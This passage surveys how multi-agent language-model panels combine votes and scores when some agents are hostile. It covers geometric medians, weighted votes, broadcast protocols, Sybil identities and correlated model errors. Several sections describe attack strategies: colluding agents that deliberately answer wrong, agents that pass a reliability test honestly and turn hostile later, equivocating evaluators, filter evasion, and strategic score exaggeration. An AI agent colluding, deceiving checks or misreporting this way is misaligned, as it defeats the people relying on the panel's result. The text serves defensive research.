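Ai and colleagues tested groups of related models that were likely to share errors, but no hostile models. Colluders could exploit their method of estimating accuracy from agreement. Suppose three honest agents are each right on 70% of two-option questions, and two colluders know the answers and always give the wrong one. The colluders always agree with each other, while two honest agents agree only 58% of the time. If no accuracy may fall below 50%, the closest fit to the agreement rates gives the colluders an accuracy of 100% and the honest agents 50%. Optimal Weight would then follow the colluders on every question, whereas majority voting would be right whenever all three honest agents were, about 34% of the time.

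Inverse Surprising Popularity is less vulnerable to collusion, because an agreement rate cannot exceed 1. In this example, each colluder has a weight of 0.475 and each honest agent has a weight of 0.44, so the result is the same as with majority voting.

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) find that about 25 questions with known answers are enough to estimate each agent's reliability. The agents also debate, and the system counts which answers each one proposes, challenges or concedes, but ignores the text of their arguments. On two-option questions the debate changed very few decisions (a net 17 out of 4,500), so the method is effectively a weighted vote on the agents' first answers.

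As with Optimal Weight, an agent that is right less than half the time on two-option questions has a negative weight, so its vote for an answer counts against that answer. In the attacks, the corrupted agents had estimated reliabilities of about 0.18 to 0.24, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for the genuine ones. Majority voting fell towards chance, while the weighted vote could do even better than it did without an attack, because the right answer can be inferred from the votes of an agent that is consistently wrong. In one case, the system chose correctly although two of its three agents were corrupted. A rule that treats all agents alike could not do that reliably, because it lacks the information that the answer key adds to the votes.

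Without hostile agents, the weighted vote was 1.7 points more accurate than majority voting. The weighted vote's protection depends on attackers behaving the same way before and after the reliability test. Stan and Napoletano acknowledge that an agent that answers honestly during the test and turns hostile later keeps its positive weight until someone repeats the test. An agent that answers wrongly during the test and receives a negative weight should also be able to push the panel away from the right answer by giving that answer later.

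## Model calls, messages and computing time

Majority voting needs no evaluators, so it uses fewer resources than scoring. Scoring requires additional model calls, messages between the agents, and arithmetic to combine the scores. The arithmetic adds by far the least overhead, although researchers have worked a good deal on speeding it up.

### Computing the median

Each step of Weiszfeld's method takes time proportional to n·d, because it measures the distance to each of n vectors of d numbers and averages the vectors. Acharya and colleagues estimate that a panel of up to 20 judges with five criteria needs microseconds to reach an accuracy of 10⁻⁸, while each judge's call takes seconds of GPU time. Their figure of a few hundred arithmetic operations covers only about one step, which takes roughly 250 operations for nine vectors of five numbers. If each step leaves 77% of the error, as in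 the earlier worked example, reducing the error by a factor of 10⁸ takes 70 steps, or 17,500 operations. A processor that performs a billion operations a second still finishes in 18 microseconds.

Weiszfeld's method can be too slow for very large inputs. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that, for n points in d dimensions, takes time proportional to n·d·log³(n/ε) and returns a point whose total distance to the inputs is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The algorithm minimizes a smoothed version of the total distance, then weakens the smoothing in stages and follows the minimizing point as it moves. Under standard theory, the number of stages would grow with √n. The paper proves that the minimizing point can move quickly in only one direction at a time. The algorithm finds that direction and searches along it, so the number of stages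 grows only with log(n/ε).

A panel gains nothing from this. For nine vectors and ε = 10⁻⁸, log³(n/ε) is already about 8,800, against 70 steps of Weiszfeld's method.

Krum and the medoid compare every pair of inputs. Blanchard and colleagues give Krum's time complexity as n²·(d + log n), and *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) lists needing less computation as an advantage of the geometric median over Krum. For a panel of nine, however, Krum needs less computation than the geometric median, because comparing only 36 pairs takes about 500 operations and some sorting.

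Finding the medoid of nine answers requires computing 36 distances. If the embeddings have 768 numbers, that takes about 83,000 operations, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. Faster methods matter only for large datasets. *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (Baharav and Tse, 2019) reports a method that samples distances at random and needs four to five orders of magnitude fewer distance computations than exact computation on such datasets.

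### Counting model calls

The score table that Jo published for DecentLLMs has ten workers and nine evaluators. Each evaluator scores all ten answers in one prompt, so the system makes 10 + 9 = 19 model calls. Majority voting would need only the ten worker calls. If the evaluators scored each answer in a separate call, the total would be 100.

The evaluators' calls also involve much more reading. If each answer is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), every evaluator reads 5,000 tokens across the ten answers. The nine evaluators together read 45,000, nine times as many as the workers wrote. Doubling the number of workers and evaluators doubles the number of calls but quadruples the reading. A hostile worker could raise the cost by sending a very long answer, so the system needs a limit on answer length.

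The agents in each group can work in parallel. Voting therefore takes as long as the slowest worker, while scoring takes as long as the slowest worker plus the slowest evaluator.

A user with 19 calls could instead ask 19 workers and take a vote, but Jo did not test whether nine more workers would be more useful than nine evaluators.

Switching from the average to the geometric median adds no model calls for a panel that already scores answers. Acharya and colleagues collected about 28,000 sets of scores from their 13 judges and released them, so other researchers can test a new aggregation rule on them without calling a model.

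### Why evaluators need reliable broadcast

The number of messages depends mainly on whether the agents trust anyone to combine the scores. If there is a trusted coordinator, each of the nine evaluators sends it one message, so there are nine in total. Without one, each evaluator sends its scores to the other eight, which makes 72 messages. Each message holds 50 numbers, five for each of the ten answers.

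A direct exchange of scores does not ensure that honest evaluators agree, because a hostile evaluator can send different scores to different recipients. Suppose four honest evaluators give answer A totals of 70, 74, 78 and 82 and answer B totals of 72, 75, 77 and 80. A fifth, hostile evaluator sends two of them 100 for A and 0 for B, and sends the other two the reverse. The first two compute medians of 78 for A and 75 for B, so they choose A. The other two compute medians of 74 for A and 77 for B, so they choose B. The user receives two honest votes for each answer, so the hostile evaluator can decide the result with its own vote.

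Reliable broadcast prevents this. *Frugal Byzantine Computing* (2021) describes a well-known pattern with three kinds of message, called Init, Echo and Ready. For nine evaluators, two of them hostile, the classic version works as follows:

- The sender sends its scores to everyone (Init).
- Each evaluator tells all the others which scores it received (Echo).
- An evaluator that counts six matching echoes announces that it is ready to accept those scores (Ready). It also does so if it sees three matching Ready messages.
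- An evaluator accepts the scores once it has five matching Ready messages.

Two different sets of scores cannot both collect six echoes, because that would take twelve echoes in total. The seven honest evaluators echo only one set each and the two hostile ones can echo both, so there are at most eleven. The Ready messages ensure that if one honest evaluator accepts the scores, all of them eventually do. Any five Ready messages include at least three from honest evaluators, and those three are enough to make every other honest evaluator send one too.

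The following table counts the messages for ten workers and nine evaluators, leaving out the user's question.

| What the agents send | Trusted coordinator | Direct exchange | Init, Echo, Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 19 | 90 | 1,530 |
| Scores | 9 | 72 | 1,368 |
| Result to the user | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 171 | 2,907 |

Jo uses a different broadcast protocol, so the numbers for DecentLLMs would differ. Any such protocol needs more than one exchange, but Jo counts a whole broadcast as one round when saying that DecentLLMs needs "only a single round of communication among evaluators".

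Since Jo assumes that users are honest, the evaluators could send their nine score messages straight to the user, whose software could compute the medians. With only one recipient, an evaluator could not send different scores to different recipients. The workers' answers would still need reliable broadcast, so that all evaluators score the same texts. The evaluators need to exchange scores only if they must agree on the result themselves, for instance to record it on a blockchain or to pay the workers.

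### One half or one third

The number of hostile evaluators the exchange can tolerate depends on what the agents know about message delays. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, while in a partially synchronous one, messages may be late for an unknown period before the network becomes reliable. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) gives the limits for agents that sign their messages, and *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015) gives the limit for a synchronous network without signatures.

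| Network | Signatures | Hostile agents | Panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Yes | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Synchronous | No | Fewer than one third | 2 |
| Partially synchronous | Yes | Fewer than one third | 2 |

Signatures help because an agent cannot alter a signed message it relays. Without them, an evaluator that receives two versions of another evaluator's scores cannot tell whether that evaluator sent both versions or another agent altered one while relaying it.

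When delays are unknown, an evaluator has to proceed after n − f of the n messages, because the f hostile evaluators may never send theirs. The missing messages may instead come from slow honest evaluators, so the messages it has received may include all f hostile ones. Honest scores are then certain to be the majority only if n − 2f > f, or f < n/3. If three of nine evaluators are hostile, an evaluator would proceed after six messages, three of which could be hostile.

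Even below that limit, the geometric median gives a slightly weaker guarantee. If two of nine evaluators are hostile and only seven scores arrive, the hostile share can rise from 2/9 to 2/7, which raises Minsker's factor C from 1.04 to 1.09.

DecentLLMs assumes a synchronous network, so its tolerance of nearly half the evaluators being hostile depends on the time limit. If the limit is too short, honest evaluators with slow models miss it. Suppose four of nine evaluators are hostile and one honest evaluator is late. The median then uses four honest and four hostile vectors, so honest vectors are no longer a majority. A long limit avoids this, but a hostile agent can make everyone wait for the full period by staying silent.

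In theory, the number of messages also matters. According to *Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n^2)* (2022), the communication needed for agreement among n agents grows with n² in the worst case, even under partial synchrony. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) presents a protocol whose communication grows with n times the number of agents that actually misbehave, so it needs less communication when few do. For a panel of nine, the difference is trivial compared with the resources a model call uses. The rounds of communication also add little time. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* describes a protocol that averages eight rounds, which would take under a second at a tenth of a second per round.

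### The latency comparison

In Jo's simulation of the systems' communication patterns, DecentLLMs had a constant delay of about 221 seconds, which Jo describes as measured from when the evaluators broadcast their scores. Sending a few thousand numbers and computing ten medians should not take nearly four minutes, so the figure probably includes model calls or long waiting periods, but Jo does not break it down.

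The growing delay of the leader-based systems depends on the assumption that every hostile agent leads before any honest one does. If each leader gets one round, a system with b hostile agents needs b + 1 rounds, or four when b = 3. If each hostile leader can use three rounds before the system replaces it, the total is at least 3b + 1, or at least ten when b = 3.

Choosing leaders at random would rarely produce this worst case. If three of ten agents are hostile and the agents lead in random order, the chance that all three hostile ones lead first is 1 in 120. On average, 0.375 hostile agents lead before the first honest one, so the system needs about 1.4 rounds instead of four. The worst case is more plausible when attackers can influence the choice of leader, as in BlockAgents, where the race to produce a block favours an attacker with fast hardware.

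### Approximate agreement

If exact agreement is too slow, the agents can settle for results that are close together. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) covers this approach for computers that train a model together without a central server. Exact agreement in a synchronous network takes t + 1 rounds, where t is the largest number of hostile participants the system is designed to tolerate. Approximate agreement only requires the results of any two honest participants to be less than a chosen distance ε apart.

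Repeatedly taking the geometric median does not guarantee that honest participants' vectors move closer together. Suppose six of eight participants are honest, three of them holding vector v and three holding w. One hostile participant sends v to the first three only, and the other sends w to the remaining three only. Each honest participant then has seven vectors, four of which match its own, so its geometric median is the vector it started with. If the hostile participants repeat this in every round, the two groups never come any closer. Cambus and colleagues use the same arrangement to prove that taking the median of only the n − t vectors that lie closest together can also fail.

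Their own algorithm does converge when t is below n/3. In each round, every participant reliably broadcasts its vector and then takes these steps:

- On each criterion, discard enough of the highest and lowest values to exclude any hostile extremes, and note the range that remains. Together, these ranges form a box.
- Compute the geometric median of every group of n − t received vectors, and find the smallest box that holds all these medians.
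- Move to the midpoint of the region where the two boxes overlap.

The largest disagreement on any criterion falls by at least half in each round. The result is also within 2√d times R of the honest participants' geometric median, where d is the number of criteria and R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the medians of all the groups. For five criteria, 2√d is about 4.5.

Approximate agreement is poorly suited to a panel of evaluators. If two of nine are hostile, exact agreement takes three rounds, while approximate agreement can take eleven to reduce a disagreement of 20 points to less than 0.01. The number of medians computed per answer in each round also grows quickly, from 36 for that panel to 14.3 million for 30 participants with t = 9. Evaluators that agree only approximately may still pick different winners when two answers have nearly equal scores. Approximate agreement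 suits training better, because small differences between the participants' models do less harm in training.

### Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code

Some designs let the language models negotiate a common value. The negotiations that Berdoz and colleagues ran took many model calls and often failed even without hostile agents. Each agent called its model twice per round, once to propose a number and once to vote on stopping, so a group of sixteen that used all 50 rounds made 1,600 calls. A program can take the median of the starting numbers without making any model calls.

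Prompt wording also affected agreement. In Qwen3-14B groups with no hostile agents, the rate of valid agreement fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the prompt mentioned that such agents might exist. The attackers in these tests could not send different messages to different recipients, so agreement could be harder to reach in a real network.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a classical filter would help honest agents agree despite hostile ones. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Some hostile agents pushed towards 0 and others towards 50. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, ordinary code removed the B smallest and B largest, where B was the number of hostile agents. Each setting was run ten times, and the share of runs that ended in agreement was as follows:

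| Temperature | B = 2, no filter | B = 2, filter | B = 4, no filter | B = 4, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With six hostile agents and no filter, the groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds, but ten rounds were enough for agreement with the filter. The developer did not need to know the exact number of hostile agents (B), since removing six values from each end also produced agreement in every run with zero, two or four hostile agents.

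The attack was easy for this filter to handle because the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas did not tell the hostile agents about the filter, and they acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by proposing values within the range of the honest agents' values. They also defined success more loosely than Berdoz and colleagues did, since the agreed number did not have to be one of the starting numbers. The filter made little difference in a second test, in which agents could reach only some of the others but usually agreed without it.

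*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents solving arithmetic problems often withstood more hostile members than the classical limit of one third, in some cases six out of seven. With six hostile members, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to agree with, so the result more likely reflects its ability to check the arithmetic and ignore the others. An agent cannot check an arbitrary number between 0 and 50 in this way. The limit of one third also applies to the worst possible attack, which a test with particular attackers may not include.

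Ordinary code can also give different results on different machines. Weiszfeld's method stops at an approximate answer, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Evaluators that compute the median separately should therefore use the same program and settings, process the vectors in the same order, and round the results before comparing them. Otherwise, two honest evaluators could pick different winners when scores are almost equal.

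## What an honest majority does not protect against

Honest evaluators that run identical code reach the same result, but that result can be wrong even when most evaluators are honest. Minsker's bound does not guarantee that most evaluators are close to the truth or that they belong to separate parties.

### Honest agents that share an error

Developers train most language models on similar data, so different models can make the same mistake. Suppose nine honest evaluators score an answer's accuracy from 0 to 20. Five overlook an error and give 18, and four notice it and give 6. The mean is 12.7, but the median is 18. The median discounts the scores of the four evaluators that noticed the error, just as it would if they came from attackers.

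*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Part of the excess over chance arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors make a panel of models less reliable whatever their cause.

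Shared errors also distort judging. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge would have given the same answer, so judges overrate models less accurate than themselves. If all the honest evaluators give a misleading answer high scores, no method of aggregating those scores can correct the result.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, not corrected for chance. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. However, the vote scored well above the average model, which was right on only 74.6% of questions, and it scored below the best model partly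 because the panel included weak models.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is no evidence for their suggestion that the group knew the answers and voting lost them, because 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

The strongest models share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Each chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% with a correlation of 0.56. The three judges have an effective panel size of 1.4, and their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely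 more than one judge alone.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

Numeric estimates have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But at 0.77, taking the median of three forecasts can correct little of a single forecast's error.

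### Where errors scatter

Shared errors are less of a problem when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, asked four models from different families to solve the same problems and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of the 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, on 3.0% of the science questions in GPQA, and on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro.

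Liu models this rate as

s^M × (probability that all M models are wrong),

where s is the probability that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right half of the time and s is 0.8. If their errors are independent, they agree on a wrong answer on 0.8⁴ × 0.5⁴ = 2.6% of questions. In Liu's model, an error correlation of 0.5 makes all four wrong on 27% of questions instead of 6%, and the rate rises to 11.2%. No count of votes can detect these cases, because the panel is unanimous.

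Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro to its multiple-choice format, but the format alone explains little. Four wrong models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all agree in only one of 729 cases.

Some apparent shared errors may come from mistakes in the tests, which can cause a correct unanimous answer to be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a GPQA question on which all four models tested gave the same answer but the answer key listed another. Manrique and colleagues found an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

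Agreement between models can be very useful when their errors scatter. In another of Liu's tests, one model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 AIME problems. The solution that the four-model panel favoured was right on 56.7% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the 12 solutions. On GPQA, the gain was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

### Choosing models that err differently

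A developer can look for models that make different errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the error correlation between frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective panel size from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best judges alone reached 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. More independent judges are therefore worth adding only if they are accurate enough.

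Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to find dissimilar models without labelled questions. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed responses from different models separately and together. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. To remove similarity that came only from using the same characters, they repeated the comparison with the bytes of each text shuffled and subtracted the part that the shuffled texts explained.

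Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. The pairs furthest apart by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the closest pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Distance in meaning, measured with embeddings, made almost no difference (0.139 compared with 0.141). The first relationship was consistent across the benchmarks but weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning. They leave open whether a panel chosen this way gives better answers.

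Labelled questions make it possible to measure shared errors directly, but an average correlation can mislead. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes cases in which a small group of judges develops a common fault. The average correlation across the panel can then fall while the majority becomes less reliable. The paper also tested a program that uses 100 labelled examples to choose between majority voting and rules that account for shared errors. The program chose majority voting on all eight outside datasets.

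### Honest agents that hold unique evidence

Sometimes the majority is wrong because only one agent has the relevant evidence. Suppose five agents score two suppliers out of 100. Four know only the prices and give supplier A 84, 85, 85 and 86. The fifth has read that A is bankrupt and gives it 10. All five give supplier B 75. A wins because its median score is 85, but B would win if the scores were averaged, because A's mean is 70.

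No rule that uses only these scores can reliably solve this problem, because a hostile agent could also have sent the 10. Minsker's bound does not help either, because if A really deserves 10, the honest spread is 76 points and the bound allows almost any result.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (June 2026) measured how much a group can depend on one member. It used HiddenBench, a set of questions whose evidence the system divides among several specialist agents. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short message and its model's internal memory of what it had read. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the coordinator gave the expected answer to about a third of 65 questions. Removing one essential specialist changed 10 of the 21 correct answers tested. This test was small, and it removed specialists by role, whether or not their messages were outliers. Even so, a rule that discounts a specialist for disagreeing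 could lose correct answers in the same way.

The remedy is to share evidence before combining scores. In the example, the fifth agent could send the bankruptcy notice to the others, which could check it and score A again. But agents then have to read one another's messages, which gives a hostile agent a chance to mislead them. A developer who cannot accept that risk can at least have a person examine large disagreements instead of discarding them.

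### One operator with many agents

All the tolerance limits are stated in terms of agents, but one person or company can run several. Suppose an open network has seven independent evaluators and one operator registers eight more. If those eight send the same vector, that vector is the geometric median, even though seven of the eight parties are honest. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a principle of one unit of force per voter, under which this operator has eight units.

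One defence is to make each identity expensive by charging a fee, checking documents or requiring dedicated hardware. At $50 per identity, the eight evaluators cost $400. This deters an attack only if controlling the result is worth less than $400, and honest operators have to pay the same fee. An invitation-only panel avoids the problem if the organizer knows who runs each agent.

Another defence is to weight evaluators by stake, meaning money that each one deposits. The weighted geometric median minimizes

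w₁·|z − x₁| + w₂·|z − x₂| + … + wₙ·|z − xₙ|,

so each input pulls with a strength equal to its weight. In the data-point test, m becomes the total weight at a vector, and r is the length of the weighted sum of the other pulls. In Minsker's bound, a becomes the hostile share of the total weight.

Suppose five honest evaluators deposit 20 units each and a hostile operator deposits 60. The hostile share is 60/160 = 37.5%, which gives C = 1.25. If the operator splits the deposit among 60 identities, its share stays the same. Without weights, those identities would make up 60 of the 65 evaluators and control the result.

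This protection requires weight to be proportional to stake. If the developer instead uses the square root of the stake, to limit the influence of rich participants, the hostile operator has 26% of the weight with a single identity but 73% after splitting its deposit among 60 identities.

Stake also measures wealth, which doesn't indicate honesty or accuracy. Any party that deposits at least half of the total can choose the result. Some systems confiscate the deposits of participants that misbehave, but a score far from the median does not prove misconduct, as the bankruptcy example shows.

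Weights can instead depend on reputation, such as an agent's accuracy on past questions with known answers. A new identity should then start with almost no weight. Otherwise an operator can gain influence by registering many identities, or escape a bad record by returning under a new name. An agent can also turn hostile after earning its weight, a weakness shared with Stan and Napoletano's weighted vote.

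If the developer knows which agents belong together, the developer can split one unit of weight among them. In the first example, each of the operator's eight evaluators would get a weight of 1/8, and the hostile share would fall from 53% to 12.5%. The same method could limit the influence of several agents that run one model, but company names don't always identify such agents. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

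### Evaluators that exaggerate

An evaluator can also follow the protocol but misreport its scores to gain influence. Economists call a rule strategyproof if no participant can get a result it prefers by misreporting. With one score per answer and an odd number of evaluators, the ordinary median is strategyproof for an evaluator that prefers results closer to its honest score. If that score is above the median, reporting a higher one changes nothing, and reporting one below the median can only move the result further away.

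With an even number of evaluators, the usual midpoint rule loses this property. If two evaluators believe 0 and 1, the result is 0.5, but the first can move it to 0 by sending −1.

The geometric median of score vectors is not strategyproof, even with an odd number of evaluators. This example follows a three-voter construction by El-Mhamdi and colleagues. On an unlimited scale, one evaluator sends (0, 0), another sends (1000, 0), and the third's true opinion is (0, 2). If the third evaluator is truthful, the geometric median is about (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 away from its opinion. If it exaggerates and sends (0, 3), the geometric median is about (0.87, 1.5), which is only 1.00 away, or 13% closer.

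El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the strategic gain as the distance after a truthful report divided by the distance after the best false one, and they prove three theorems about it. The gain here is about 1.15.

When there are two or more criteria, there is no fixed limit, valid for every set of votes, on how much a voter can gain by misreporting its opinion. For any factor, El-Mhamdi and colleagues can construct a case in which one voter gains more than that. They expect strong incentives to be rare, because in these cases the other voters' vectors lie almost along a line and the strategic voter's opinion is at a very particular point. A single voter still cannot move the median wherever it likes, so the result is consistent with the breakdown point, but the voter may bring the median much closer to its own opinion when the truthful result was already fairly near.

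The second theorem limits the gain only for large groups, so it gives no guarantee for a panel of five or nine. It assumes at least five criteria and many other voters whose vectors come independently from a smooth distribution. With high probability, the gain is at most about 1 + α. The other voters' pulls resist a small shift, and α depends on how much that resistance varies with direction. If resistance is equal in every direction, α is 0. If it is four times as strong in one direction as in another, α is between 0.25 and 3. Resistance is weakest on criteria where opinions are widely spread, so voters have the most incentive to exaggerate on those criteria.

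The third theorem covers voters that care more about some criteria than others, and medians computed after stretching the criteria's scales. The limit on what a voter can gain by misreporting is looser when the voter cares most about the criterion that divides the panel. In a large group, stretching the scales by the right amounts can remove that voter's incentive to misreport. But the right amounts depend on the voter's priorities, so a single choice may not suit a panel whose members have different priorities.

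The coordinate-wise median is a better choice if exaggeration is the main concern. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is strategyproof for individual voters, though not for groups that coordinate their votes.

All these results assume that an evaluator wants the combined scores to match its own. Evaluators may care only about which answer wins, and then they can gain by exaggerating even under the ordinary median. Suppose an evaluator honestly gives answer A 75 points and answer B 74. A second evaluator gives A 70 and B 76, and a third gives A 85 and B 90. The medians are 75 for A and 76 for B, so B wins. If the first evaluator gives A 100 instead, the median for A rises to 85 and A wins.

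### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues' protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (May 2026), does not combine evaluators' scores at all. Because each agent uses its scores only to revise its own answer, exaggerating a score has no direct effect on anyone else. The protocol works as follows:

- Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1.
- It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents it has a direct link to.
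- It scores each neighbour's answer with its own model.
- Among the neighbours that score lower than its own answer, it discards up to F with the lowest scores.
- It prompts its model to revise the answer, using the remaining answers and their scores.

The agents repeat the last four steps for a set number of rounds. Lee and colleagues count n·(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Seven agents and six rounds therefore take 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote.

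The protocol allows each agent to have at most F Byzantine neighbours, a count that includes honest agents with weak models. It also requires the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. If seven agents are all linked, the hardest case is a split into three and four. Each member of the smaller group then has four neighbours outside it, so the network is 4-robust and F can be 3. Some networks with fewer links are equally robust.

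Under this condition, every agent has more than F neighbours, so some answers always remain after filtering. Even after each agent ignores up to F neighbours, at least one agent's answer can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Every answer a reliable agent keeps also scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent's own model assigns these scores, so this guarantee does not make the answers correct.

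Lee and colleagues compare Self-Anchored Consensus with CP-WBFT, a method that gives more influence to agents that report high confidence. In one test on questions from HMMT-25, a mathematics competition, four honest agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile agents sent a weaker model's answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0. After six rounds, the majority of honest agents was right on 93.3% of questions with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT.

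The four honest agents had answered every question correctly before they exchanged any messages. A simple vote on those first answers would have been right every time, by at least four to three. Both protocols made the honest agents less accurate, though Self-Anchored Consensus lowered their accuracy much less than CP-WBFT did. The attack also targeted CP-WBFT's main weakness, which is that it relies on the confidence agents report. Self-Anchored Consensus does not use reported confidence.

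Honestly reported confidence may not be reliable either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* looked at 12 GPQA questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same wrong answer. Average confidence in those answers was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. Twelve questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but giving more weight to confident agents would have reinforced these errors.

Discussion helped more when the honest agents differed in ability. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, four agents ran Qwen3-4B, two ran the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B and one was hostile. With Self-Anchored Consensus, the weaker agents' average accuracy rose from 42–44% to 55–60%, depending on the network, and the stronger agents' average rose from 68% to 71–72%. A fair test of the protocol's value would compare its final majority answer with a vote on the agents' first answers.

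If most of the agents make the same error, their models may give the wrong answer high scores, and the filter in Lee and colleagues' protocol will keep it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can reject correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of attack, on groups of seven and nine agents. They did not compare their protocol with geometric-median aggregation, so there is no evidence about which is more robust.
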